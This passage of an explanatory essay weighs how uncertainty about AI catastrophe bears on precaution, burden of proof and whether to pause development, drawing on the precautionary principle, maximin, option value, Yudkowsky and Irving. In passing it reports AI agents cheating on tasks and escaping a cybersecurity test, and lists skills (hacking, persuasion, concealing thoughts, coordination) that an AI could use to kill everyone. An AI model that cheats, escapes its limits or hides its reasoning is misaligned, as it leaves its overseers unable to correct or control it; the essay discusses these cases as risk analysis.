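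A wider range can also make great benefits more likely, so a higher chance of harm is not enough to decide whether to hold AI back. If a system above 130 could cure most diseases, then with a mean of 100 the same doubling would raise the chance of getting such a system from 0.1% to 6.7%. Whether that is worth a 15.9% chance of grave harm depends on how bad the harm is and whether safeguards could prevent it without also preventing the cures.

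More uncertainty should therefore increase a person's worry when their best guess is that AI will fall short of the dangerous level and the new doubt doesn't change that guess. It should reduce worry when their best guess is that AI will pass that level, or when the doubt comes from finding a flaw in the case for danger. Many people who say "nobody understands intelligence, so I'm not worried" expect AI to stay harmless, so for them more uncertainty is usually a reason to worry more.

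## Does ignorance justify precaution, and who has to prove what?

A person who concludes that AI deserves more worry still has to decide what to do about it. In environmental and health policy, governments often turn to the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules for dealing with threats that scientists do not fully understand. Boyer-Kassem explains in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) that the principle has become increasingly important in international treaties since the 1980s, but that no single wording is generally accepted.

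The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to postpone cost-effective measures against it. A government can still decline to act because a measure costs too much. The stronger Wingspread Statement of 1998 calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. An even stronger version would phase out or heavily restrict any activity that could lead to a catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism.

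The weak version is enough to defeat the argument that, because nobody has proved AI dangerous, nobody needs to act. Some critics call it trivial because no one would say that precautions require certainty. But arguing for restraint from ignorance alone requires a strong version, and strong versions are much harder to defend.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle already binds governments. They consider it a general principle of international law and think that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about the size of that risk. They point out that neither the European Union's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's AI treaty directly addresses extinction, and they acknowledge that lawyers still debate exactly what the principle requires.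 Even if they are right, a duty to regulate doesn't determine whether a government should demand safety tests, issue licenses or ban something outright.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

Some philosophers interpret precaution as *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The numbers in this table are invented, with higher ones better:

| Option | If superintelligence is safe | If it is dangerous | Worst outcome |
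|---|---|---|---|
| Build it | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Hold back | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Maximin favors holding back because the worst outcome is then 10 instead of −1,000. Expected value favors holding back only if the chance of danger is above about 8%, where building is also worth about 10. Maximin ignores probabilities, so it would favor holding back even if the chance of danger were one in a trillion, just as it would rule out crossing a road to collect a prize because of the slight chance of being hit by a car.

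The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 that people should use maximin only under certain conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls:

1. People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have outcomes they cannot accept.
4. The threat is realistic.

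AI meets the first condition fairly well, since nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe. It also meets the third, because hardly anyone would accept extinction.

The fourth is more controversial. Hopster observes that scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that a threat has to be a realistic possibility, not a far-fetched fantasy. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system with the wrong aims causes a disaster, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. But a risk can be speculative in this sense and still realistic. It would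 have been reasonable to prepare for an impact while the estimate stood at 2%.

The second condition is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. In the table, building a safe superintelligence is worth 90 more than holding back, and that difference may matter a great deal to a patient with an incurable disease. If less powerful AI could provide most of the cures and wealth, people would lose much less by forgoing only superintelligence, and the condition would be easier to meet.

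The condition also assumes that holding back guarantees some minimum. Suppose we add a third possibility, a pandemic that only superintelligence could stop. If holding back would then result in −1,000, the worst outcomes of building and holding back are equal, so the two options tie under maximin. If it would result in −1,100, building is the better option under maximin. The choice therefore depends on which disasters we think to include, and nobody has a complete list for AI.

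Gardiner hoped that his conditions would capture the core of precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) replies that ship navigation involves different precautionary practices that nobody can rank from weak to strong. For example, a captain can slow down in fog, post a lookout or carry more lifeboats, and none of these is a stronger form of another. The same is true of testing an AI system, limiting its internet access and refusing to build it.

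Ignorance is only one possible reason to focus on the worst case. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (Buchak, 2023) distinguishes *ambiguity aversion* from *risk avoidance*. An ambiguity-averse person who can't settle on a probability acts as if the odds were unfavorable. A risk-avoidant person gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when the odds are known. If scientists worked out that superintelligence had exactly a 5% chance of being dangerous, an ambiguity-averse person, whose caution came from not knowing the odds, might then support building it, while a risk-avoidant person might still refuse.

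### When every option carries a risk

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything. A rule against doing anything that could plausibly cause serious harm would forbid building superintelligence. It would also forbid banning it, because a ban could plausibly deprive people of a cure for the next pandemic or let a less careful country build superintelligence first.

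Regulators faced such a dilemma in the 1970s, when scientists found that nitrites, which manufacturers used to preserve bacon, can react in the body to form substances that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. A strict rule against plausible harm would have forbidden both using nitrites and removing them. In 1978, the US Department of Agriculture instead required bacon makers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within about a year, nearly all bacon had no measurable levels of the cancer-causing substances.

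Defenders of precaution can learn from this example to compare the risks on both sides and look for a third option. But regulators who do this are weighing risks against each other, which the strong rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

The philosopher Martin Peterson raised a more formal objection in 2006. He proved that even a modest-looking version of the principle contradicts other plausible rules for making decisions. Suppose painkiller A kills 1 in 10,000 patients, while painkiller B kills 3 in 10,000 but relieves much more pain. If that difference in death rates is large enough to matter, precaution favors A. Peterson also assumes a second rule, that people can trade some extra risk of death for a good enough chance of an ordinary benefit. If B relieves enough pain to be as good a choice as A under that rule, nobody can follow both.

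Boyer-Kassem gives three replies:

- **Unknown outcomes.** Peterson's proof requires a list of everything that could happen. People often want precaution when they lack such a list, as when they began using the chemicals that later turned out to damage the ozone layer.
- **Trade-offs.** Anyone who thinks that no ordinary benefit can make up for a catastrophe already rejects Peterson's assumption about trade-offs, so it is no surprise that the two conflict.
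- **The wrong rule.** Peterson's version compares only the likeliest fatal outcome of each option. Suppose a repair team can fix a leaking nuclear plant in two ways. The first has a single 10% chance of killing the team. The second could kill it in eight different ways, each with a 3% chance, for a total of 24%. Peterson's version favors the second method, because 3% is less than 10%, but no sensible advocate of precaution would.

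The third reply is convincing about Peterson's wording, but it doesn't remove the conflict over trade-offs. The two philosophers did not settle the matter. Peterson said he could answer every objection in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), but Boyer-Kassem said Peterson had not done so in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, then proved more generally that the conflict arises even when people cannot compare every probability or every value. The conflict requires only one pair of options in which the one with a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe is still acceptable. Most people accept some such pair, for instance when a patient chooses a riskier operation because it offers a better chance of walking again.

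Stewart also explores a way to keep both kinds of reasoning, by weighing trade-offs first and using precaution only to choose among the options that remain. Suppose reasonable estimates of the chance that superintelligence is dangerous run from 1% to 20%. In the table, building has the higher expected value at 1% and holding back does at 20%, so both options remain and precaution favors holding back. If reasonable estimates ran only from 0.1% to 5%, building would have the higher expected value throughout and precaution would play no part. In this approach, ignorance supports caution when it leaves both options open, which depends on how wide the range of estimates is and where it lies.

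### Tiny chances of enormous harm

In a problem philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger says that unless you hand over your wallet, he will use magic to kill a trillion people on other planets. You think there is one chance in a billion that he is telling the truth. The expected number of deaths is then 1,000, so by this arithmetic you should hand over the wallet. If you lower the chance to one in a trillion, he can raise the threat to a quadrillion people, and the expected number of deaths is still 1,000.

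Some regulators ignore any risk below a certain probability, called a *de minimis* threshold. Boyer-Kassem notes that without one, people could demand precautions against any far-fetched possibility. But small risks can add up. Suppose a government ignores any chance of catastrophe below one in a million and approves 100,000 projects, each with an independent one-in-two-million chance of causing one. The chance that at least one project causes a catastrophe is about 5%.

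The philosopher Huw Price thinks that Pascal's mugging has little to do with AI. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he defends the principle that the more harm something could do, the less likely it has to be before people must take it seriously. He uses the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from an AI that could wipe out humanity. With 8 billion people alive, a chance of one in 10 million amounts to 800 expected deaths. The median forecaster in the 2022 tournament gave extinction from AI a 0.38% chance by 2100, which is 38,000 times Price's limit. Estimates like this are far too high to count as Pascal's mugging.

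Price's reply works if these estimates are somewhat reliable. If forecasters chose 0.38% mainly because they did not want to say zero, the number is weak evidence about the risk. And even if the risk is large, a proposed safeguard might lower it by only one part in a billion.

The benchmark also leaves out the benefits. People accept the risk of flying because they want to get somewhere, and a system that could prevent millions of deaths might justify more risk than an airliner. Price's low bar is most convincing as a reason to investigate a danger, since the burden of investigating is small compared with extinction, but a government needs further reasons to ban something that could save many lives.

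### How often are alarms false?

If precautions usually turned out to be unnecessary, that would count against the precautionary principle, whatever its logic. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called overreactions to health or environmental risks. They accepted only four as regulatory false alarms. They found the danger was real in about a third of the cases, and that scientists still didn't know in another third. The rest included scares on which no regulator had acted and cases in which critics had considered only part of the danger.

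The four false alarms, all American, were:

- **Swine flu.** In 1976, the government began vaccinating the whole population against a flu epidemic that never came.
- **Saccharin.** In 1977, regulators required warning labels on this sweetener because it caused bladder cancer in rats. The mechanism turned out not to apply to people.
- **Corn blight.** In 1971, the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn, wrongly expecting a plant disease to destroy much of the harvest again.
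- **Food irradiation.** For years, regulators were reluctant to let companies kill germs in food with radiation, which later reviews found safe.

Acting on an alarm can be reasonable even if the alarm turns out to be false. The 1976 flu virus had killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and it resembled the 1918 virus, which killed 40 to 50 million people. The vaccination program had a budget of $135 million, while the 1968 flu pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, it was worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5%. This simple calculation leaves out deaths from the vaccine's side effects, which a full assessment would have to include.

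The 88 cases came from lists of alleged overreactions, most of them from just four publications. Hansen and Tickner thought the critics were right in four cases, or about 5%. Finding out how often precautions in general are unnecessary would require a representative sample of all precautionary rules, including those that nobody complained about.

The definition of a false alarm also affects the count. Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if a regulator had acted and scientists were later at least 67% confident that the activity did not pose the suspected risk, so undecided cases were excluded. If every undecided case eventually qualified, the total would rise from four to about 33, or 38% of the list. Requiring regulatory action also excludes the fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no such link, but many British parents had already stopped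 vaccinating their children.

The count first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, praised the idea of checking the record but objected that the article used questionable criteria and so labeled many highly uncertain risks as real. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published their criteria so that others could repeat the work.

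The agency's record of missed dangers has a selection problem too. The case studies in its first volume, published in 2001, were all of early warnings that people had ignored. The editors also asked industry for examples of unnecessary precautions, but received none they considered suitable. A collection of ignored warnings that came true shows that ignoring warnings can do great harm, but not how often warnings come true.

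The record matters for AI mainly because it undermines the claim that precaution usually turns out to be foolish. The false alarms it describes cost mostly money, and scientists could keep testing saccharin while shops sold it with a warning label. Wrongly banning superintelligence might mean forgoing much larger benefits, and people might never discover the mistake because nobody would build the system that could reveal it. But if superintelligence were wrongly allowed, people might not survive to learn from the mistake.

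### When nobody can say whether a risk passes the threshold

A precautionary rule usually needs a threshold, a level of probability at which precautions begin. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, shows what happens when people can't tell whether the probability of AI *sentience*, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, meets that threshold. People who ignore the welfare of sentient AI systems could cause suffering on an industrial scale, while people who protect systems that aren't sentient waste resources that could help humans and animals.

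Advocates of precaution propose low-cost protections for any AI system with a high enough chance of being sentient. Suppose the threshold is 10%. If scientists could put a system's chance between 20% and 40%, the protections would apply. But theories of consciousness disagree so deeply that a careful scientist might put it between 0.1% and 60%, and then it is unclear whether the protections apply. McClelland does not expect better measurements to solve the problem, because nobody can explain why any physical process is conscious.

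Some philosophers would avoid the dilemma by not building any AI whose consciousness is uncertain. McClelland replies that people disagree about which systems are uncertain cases. Some are confident that today's language models are not conscious, while others consider the question open. A ban on uncertain cases would therefore cover different systems depending on who applied it.

The same difficulty affects precautions against catastrophe. Officials could agree in advance to act on the highest reasonable estimate, but then they would have to agree on which estimates are reasonable. A state would face this problem as soon as it tried to decide which systems Druzin and colleagues' legal duty covers.

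McClelland proposes asking whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, rather than whether it is conscious. A system without such states cannot be sentient. In the same way, we know that sharks do not experience color, whether or not they are conscious, because they lack the cells needed to tell colors apart. Researchers can look for states that would feel good or bad without first explaining consciousness, and McClelland suggests that developers avoid building systems that have them.

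McClelland mentions research that found "functional emotions" in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. If such states count, this rule might already exclude some of the most useful systems. McClelland accepts that the rule could have a downside but says critics have to prove that AI progress requires such states.

A similar substitution could help with dangerous AI. Engineers can't yet determine a system's aims, but they can check whether it has access to weapons, bank accounts or its own code. A system without that access has fewer ways to do harm. This check is less conclusive than the one for sharks, because a capable system might gain access later, as the OpenAI agents did when they escaped a cybersecurity test.

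### Who has to prove what?

When neither side can prove its case, the outcome often depends on which side has the burden of proof. Price argues that this burden should reflect how bad each mistake would be. Criminal courts put it on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. Emergency rooms do the reverse when they suspect a heart attack, treating many healthy people as possibly ill to avoid missing a sick one.

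Suppose a needless restriction does harm C, and failing to restrict a real danger does harm L. Restricting is the better choice when the probability of danger is above C/(C + L). If a missed danger is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless restriction, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If it is only 10 times as harmful, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. By the same reasoning, a jury needs to be about 91% sure of guilt to convict if a wrongful conviction is 10 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

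Price concludes that people who want to set aside concerns about extinction must meet a very high standard, and that anyone who calls this unfair has not understood risk management. He draws a lesson from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had argued for hours that launching in cold weather was too dangerous, but their own managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. NASA's management had said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

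Price acknowledges that the *Challenger* engineers had clearer expertise, because they had worked on the part that failed. AI experts disagree about systems that nobody has built. The formula's threshold also depends on how much a person values the benefits of AI. Price can therefore show that the two sides need different amounts of evidence, but not exactly how much.

The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, puts the burden of proof on developers. It calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. Drug companies similarly have to show that a medicine is safe before they may sell it. But regulators let them gather that evidence in small trials, and it isn't obvious what a small trial of superintelligence would be.

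AI experts may also never reach a consensus. If they stay as divided as they were in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the prohibition would last indefinitely. Supporters can answer that people shouldn't take a risk that so many experts consider grave. Opponents can reply that if nobody can meet the conditions for lifting a temporary ban, the ban is in effect permanent, and its supporters should defend it as a permanent ban.

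The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen puts the burden of proof on people who warn of catastrophe. In a 2023 essay, he called their position unscientific and asked what testable hypothesis they were proposing, what would prove it false, and how anyone would know when danger was near. These are good questions, and people who want restrictions should answer them. They can do so for many steps of their argument, for example by predicting how often AI agents will cheat or try to escape their limits. But they can't test the last step, human extinction, because nobody would survive to observe the result.

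Like Cowen, Andreessen also expects AI to bring enormous benefits, and that forecast is just as hard to test in advance.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their demand for proof on political legitimacy. They appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore treat requiring a license to build AI models differently from spending public money on defenses against AI attacks, since only the license requirement restricts what people may do. They say that many opponents of California's AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had no financial interest in it but thought the state was exceeding its authority for unconvincing reasons.

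This principle is most persuasive when people disagree about values. A government shouldn't ban a food because one religion considers it unclean. But the dispute about extinction seems to be mostly about facts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyze guests' arguments on Lex Fridman's podcast. On extinction, optimists and pessimists differed mainly about forecasts and what causes what. For instance, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from failures. The guests on one podcast may not represent everyone, and people's stated reasons may not be their real ones.

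Governments often restrict freedom on the basis of disputed facts. A city may forbid building on a flood plain while engineers still disagree about how often the river will flood. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the engineers have past floods and hydrological models to work from, and that nobody has anything comparable for extinction from AI. This difference is a reason to demand better justification for severe restrictions than for mild ones.

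But people who never agreed to a risk have a claim to justification too, just as developers do, and they can reasonably object if a company builds something that might kill everyone. A homeowner is free to keep fireworks, but the neighbors have a say about a ton of explosives in the basement, even if the owner sincerely believes they will never go off. The principle of reasonable rejection therefore requires a government to justify restrictions to the people they limit and to justify allowing a danger to the people exposed to it.

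Narayanan and Kapoor are right that governments should start with measures that help whichever view turns out to be correct, such as making society more resilient. But governments will still face harder choices, because some measures that would make a superintelligence easier to control would also concentrate power in a few companies.

### Doubt as a political tool

People sometimes demand proof because they want delay. In the 1950s, tobacco companies began promoting doubt about whether smoking causes cancer, and other industries later copied them. Exxon's scientists told its executives about the risk of climate change from the late 1970s. Yet the company's executives publicly emphasized scientific uncertainty once governments began to consider cutting emissions in the early 1990s, as Lewandowsky, Pancost and Ballard recount in *Uncertainty is Exxon's friend, but it's not ours* (2015).

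In 2018, the risk researcher Seth Baum asked whether superintelligence could become the subject of a campaign to spread doubt, like those for tobacco and fossil fuels. He distinguished intellectual skepticism, which aims at a better understanding, from politicized skepticism, which has some other aim, such as avoiding regulation. He found no campaign on that scale, and only two of 45 projects to build AGI dismissed concerns about its risks. But he thought the conditions for one existed, because large companies might have profits to protect and doubt is easy to sustain about a technology that nobody has built.

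Baum also saw milder forms of self-interest. Some AI researchers remembered when exaggerated promises had led to disappointment and funding cuts, so they had a reason to play down talk of superintelligence. Some executives who dismissed the danger ran companies that regulation might hurt. Baum did not claim to know their motives, and he noted that a person can have intellectual and political reasons at the same time.

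A person's motive for raising a doubt does not determine whether the doubt is sound. Exxon's public doubts were misleading because they conflicted with the evidence, including the findings of its own scientists. If the evidence had supported them, they would have been right even though Exxon profited from them. Likewise, LeCun's company would benefit if language models reached a dead end, but whether they do depends on how the models work.

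Motive matters when we have to take somebody's word for something. If a company would call its model safe whether or not it was, its statement is not evidence that the model is safe. An employee who loses a job by reporting a danger gives somewhat better evidence, since people seldom sacrifice a job for a claim they don't believe, though they can still be mistaken.

Interested parties can also exaggerate what AI can do. A company that describes its next model as almost too powerful to release may attract investors, and one that calls for strict licenses may be trying to keep out smaller rivals. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* said that talk of an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms" by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price objects that the editors questioned scientists' motives without having the expertise to dismiss their concerns. Many of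 the people who warn about AI work at universities and have no AI company to promote.

The editors' point still applies to the companies, which have reasons to sound powerful to investors and harmless to regulators. A regulator can check for this by asking a company to submit both its safety report and the test results behind its claims to investors, and to explain any differences between them.

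## Should action wait until more is known?

A regulator may read a company's safety report and test results and still be unable to tell whether its next model is dangerous. People who say that nobody knows enough yet, and that it is better to wait for more evidence, can mean opposite things. Some mean that governments should hold off on safeguards while companies keep building. Others mean that companies should hold off on building while researchers find out whether it is safe.

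### Turbojet safety in 1920

LeCun makes the best-known case for delaying safeguards. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* reproduces a statement in which he compares worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI today to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. Engineers made jets reliable by building them, seeing how they failed and fixing the faults, and in 1920 they had no turbojets to learn from. In his view, nobody has a credible design for superhuman AI either, so people who debate its safety "are discussing the sex of angels". He expects engineers to refine AI step by step. He accepts that mistakes may hurt some people, but not that they could wipe out humanity.

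In a 2023 interview with TIME, Yann LeCun said that people who fear a sudden AI takeover imagine absurdly reckless builders. He compared this to someone in 1960 planning to put a thousand people on an untested jet and send it across the Atlantic.

The history of jets shows how well step-by-step refinement can work. The first jet airliner, the Comet, entered service in 1952. Two broke up in the air in early 1954, killing all 56 people aboard. Airlines stopped flying the plane. Investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurized the cabin until the metal cracked. Designers of later airliners learned from the result, which nobody could have told them in 1920.

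But TIME pointed out in an editor's note to the interview that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. The method also requires that people survive to study what went wrong. LeCun's case for waiting therefore depends on his claim that no mistake with AI could kill everyone, which is about how bad the danger is, not when to deal with it.

LeCun has used the same comparison against regulation. According to the trade news site CoinGeek, he likened regulating AI to regulating jet airlines in the mid-1920s, about 15 years before the first jet flew. The United States did begin regulating aviation then. Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, federal officials licensed pilots, certified aircraft and investigated accidents. As LeCun's comparison suggests, a rule about turbine blades would have been useless in 1926. But later agencies could still use the practice of investigating crashes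 when jets arrived.

AI developers in late 2026 also have much more to study than engineers had in 1920, including agents that have cheated on tasks and escaped a cybersecurity test. LeCun can answer that these agents run on language models, which he doesn't expect to lead to superhuman AI. Some of the work on making them safe will not carry over if he is right, but if he is wrong, companies that follow his advice will delay safety work on the systems that do lead to superhuman AI.

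### Will anyone recognize the moment to act?

People who want to delay safeguards until the danger is near need a way to tell when it is near. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that they will not get one. He starts from an experiment, published by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley in 1968, in which students filled out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Everyone wanted to look calm, so anyone who looked around saw other people looking calm.

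A fire alarm lets people leave a building without feeling foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. It does this even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yudkowsky predicts that people will never get such a signal for AGI, only evidence that they can always argue about.

He gives several reasons. Even the people who make a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Experts also tend to judge how far off AGI is by how hard their own work feels, but work at the frontier always feels hard, whatever the tools. And when a machine passes a milestone, critics can reasonably conclude that the task needed less intelligence than they had thought. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test and creating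 art among the tasks some people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI. Machines have since done them all without convincing most people that AGI was imminent.

Events in 2026 fit his prediction. In January some experts thought AGI had arrived, while others thought it was nowhere near. In September a researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew attention to warnings from inside the industry. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, described a struggle to turn those warnings into action.

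If experts would disagree just as much when AGI is three years away as when it is thirty years away, their disagreement is no evidence for either date. The lack of consensus that AGI is close therefore doesn't show that we have time. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that AGI must be close either, and he does not claim that it must be.

Yudkowsky is less convincing when he suggests that people will not act without an agreed sign. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole over Antarctica. The leaders of OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence in November 2026 without waiting for experts to agree that it was near.

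His practical advice holds up better. He noticed that people who planned to donate to MIRI "next year" were often still planning to donate "next year" a year later. He therefore advises anyone who means to work on AI safety later to spend a couple of hours every six months writing down their best current plan, and to publish it even if it is bad. A government that prefers to wait could similarly state what evidence would make it act and what it would then do.

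### Irving's case for a pause

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) agrees with Yudkowsky that clarity will not come in time, and concludes that companies should pause AI development now. Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was later chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. He doesn't claim the number is precise. It reflects his uncertainty about several of the most basic debates about AI, which he expects to stay open until it is too late to change course.

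According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving thinks an AI system would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people to act for it, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. He thinks companies deliberately train for very similar skills.

Irving expects the debates to stay open because people's evidence will get worse. *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* summarizes an interview in which he describes a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence. Until then, people can mostly judge what a model produces and fix its mistakes. Afterward, older models will provide more and more of the feedback used to train new ones. A pause at that stage would come too late for people to check much themselves.

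The 50% is open to the same objection as Alexander's rule for total uncertainty, because an unsettled debate doesn't make its two sides equally likely. But Irving's case for a pause could hold even if the number were much lower. The case is weaker on what happens during the pause, because if researchers end it with the same disagreements, they have only postponed the gamble. It therefore depends on the claim that researchers would learn more during a pause than during a race.

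That claim is plausible for questions about existing models, which companies now replace faster than anyone can study them. It is less plausible for questions about much more capable models. Pachocki doubts that OpenAI can soon develop a satisfactory theory of how training generalizes without help from more powerful AI, and a long pause would rule out that help.

### What waiting is worth

Economists have worked out when waiting for information is worthwhile. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will value it in the future. An owner who preserves the area can still develop it later, but development is irreversible. The same year, Claude Henry showed that people who treat the average of the possible outcomes as certain choose irreversible projects too often, because they ignore *option value*, the worth of keeping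 a choice open until more is known.

Suppose a company can deploy an AI system that has a 90% chance of being safe and producing a gain of 20, and a 10% chance of being dangerous and causing a loss of 100. If the company waits a year, the gain shrinks by a tenth to 18, because people go without the system in the meantime:

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 | 8 |
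| Wait, learn the truth, deploy only if safe | 0.9 × 18 | 16.2 |
| Wait, learn nothing, deploy anyway | 0.9 × 18 − 0.1 × 100 | 6.2 |

Deploying now looks like a good choice, since its expected value is positive, at 8. Waiting is worth 16.2, about twice as much, if the company learns the truth in the meantime. If it learns nothing, waiting is worth only 6.2, because the delay reduces the value by 1.8. The option value is the difference between the two outcomes of waiting, which is 10.

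Waiting can be the better choice even if the company learns only part of the truth. Suppose a test catches some dangerous systems and never flags a safe one. If it catches 18% of the dangerous ones, waiting is worth 6.2 + 0.18 × 10 = 8, the same as deploying now. If it catches more, waiting is better. False alarms raise this threshold. If the test also flags 10% of safe systems, and the company cancels every system it flags, the test has to catch about 34% of the dangerous ones to justify the wait.

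How long it takes to learn the truth also matters. If each year of waiting removes a tenth of the remaining gain, waiting for the truth is worth 8.6 when it takes seven years and 7.7 when it takes eight, so the company should wait at most seven. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 to give society more time to prepare. With a delay of 13 years, waiting for the truth is worth only 4.6, but if each year removes 1% of the gain instead of 10%, it is worth 15.8. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a long delay because they expect the benefits to shrink at different rates.

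Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich found in 2000 that the prospect of learning doesn't always favor caution. They studied a pollutant that builds up while scientists learn how harmful it is. Expecting better information is a reason to keep options open, but it can also be a reason to take more risk now, because people will know better how to respond later. In one standard case, without irreversibility, better information later justifies polluting less today only if a 1% rise in a person's consumption lowers the value of an extra dollar to them by less than 1%. Many economists think the value falls faster than that. So when people can still correct the damage, expecting to know more later can be a reason to go ahead.

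Sometimes people can learn only by trying. Suppose the company runs a trial at a tenth of full scale, which reveals whether the system is safe, and deploys the rest a year later if it is. If the harm shrinks in proportion to the trial, the trial is worth 0.9 × (2 + 16.2) − 0.1 × 10, or about 15.4, nearly as much as learning the truth without any trial. LeCun has this situation in mind with jets, since a test flight risks one plane. But if even a small trial of a dangerous system could cause the full loss of 100, the trial is worth only about 6.4, less than deploying at once, because it has the full risk of deployment and delays most of the gain.

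### What waiting can destroy

Some effects of waiting are permanent, though the example treats waiting as reversible. A patient who dies in the year before a cure arrives never benefits from it. The lost tenth of the gain represents the loss to such patients, and anyone who thinks superintelligence would soon cure most diseases should use a larger fraction.

A pause might also become permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI has advanced quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and that their enthusiasm would be hard to revive after a pause. For wolajacy, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the fear of a permanent pause bizarre. She compares it to the objection of a person on fire who doesn't want to be put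 out because they might never get warm again. She thinks people are unlikely to forget about superintelligence if it would be so valuable.

The history of AI supports Grace on this point. Funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered both times. But those collapses followed disappointing results rather than a legal ban, and governments may take longer to give up the power to restrict AI than investors took to return.

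Kapoor and Narayanan raise that concern in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They recall that terrorists' use of dynamite helped bring about a lasting expansion of government surveillance. They also describe how the US government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, before courts and officials rolled the restrictions back. So controls don't always last. Claude Henry's reasoning applies to controls too, so a government should demand more evidence before adopting one it can't easily repeal.

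Waiting is worth less if rivals do not wait. If another company is sure to deploy the same untested system, and everyone suffers if it is dangerous, then waiting no longer prevents the loss and is worth 6.2, even if the first company learns the truth. If the rival deploys with probability q, waiting is worth 16.2 − 10q. This is more than 8 as long as q is below 82%, so on these numbers waiting is the better choice unless the rival is very likely to deploy. However, the calculation leaves out what a company gains by being first, and a rival that takes less care than the first company would make waiting less attractive.

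### Can people find out in time?

Narayanan and Kapoor think research can reduce the uncertainty about catastrophic misalignment, which is part of what they mean by calling it a speculative risk. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute contrasts this risk with nuclear war. If an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, the number mostly reflects uncertainty about how events may unfold, which more observation is unlikely to settle. The path of the asteroid YR4, by contrast, was already fixed, and a few more weeks of observations showed that it would miss the Earth.

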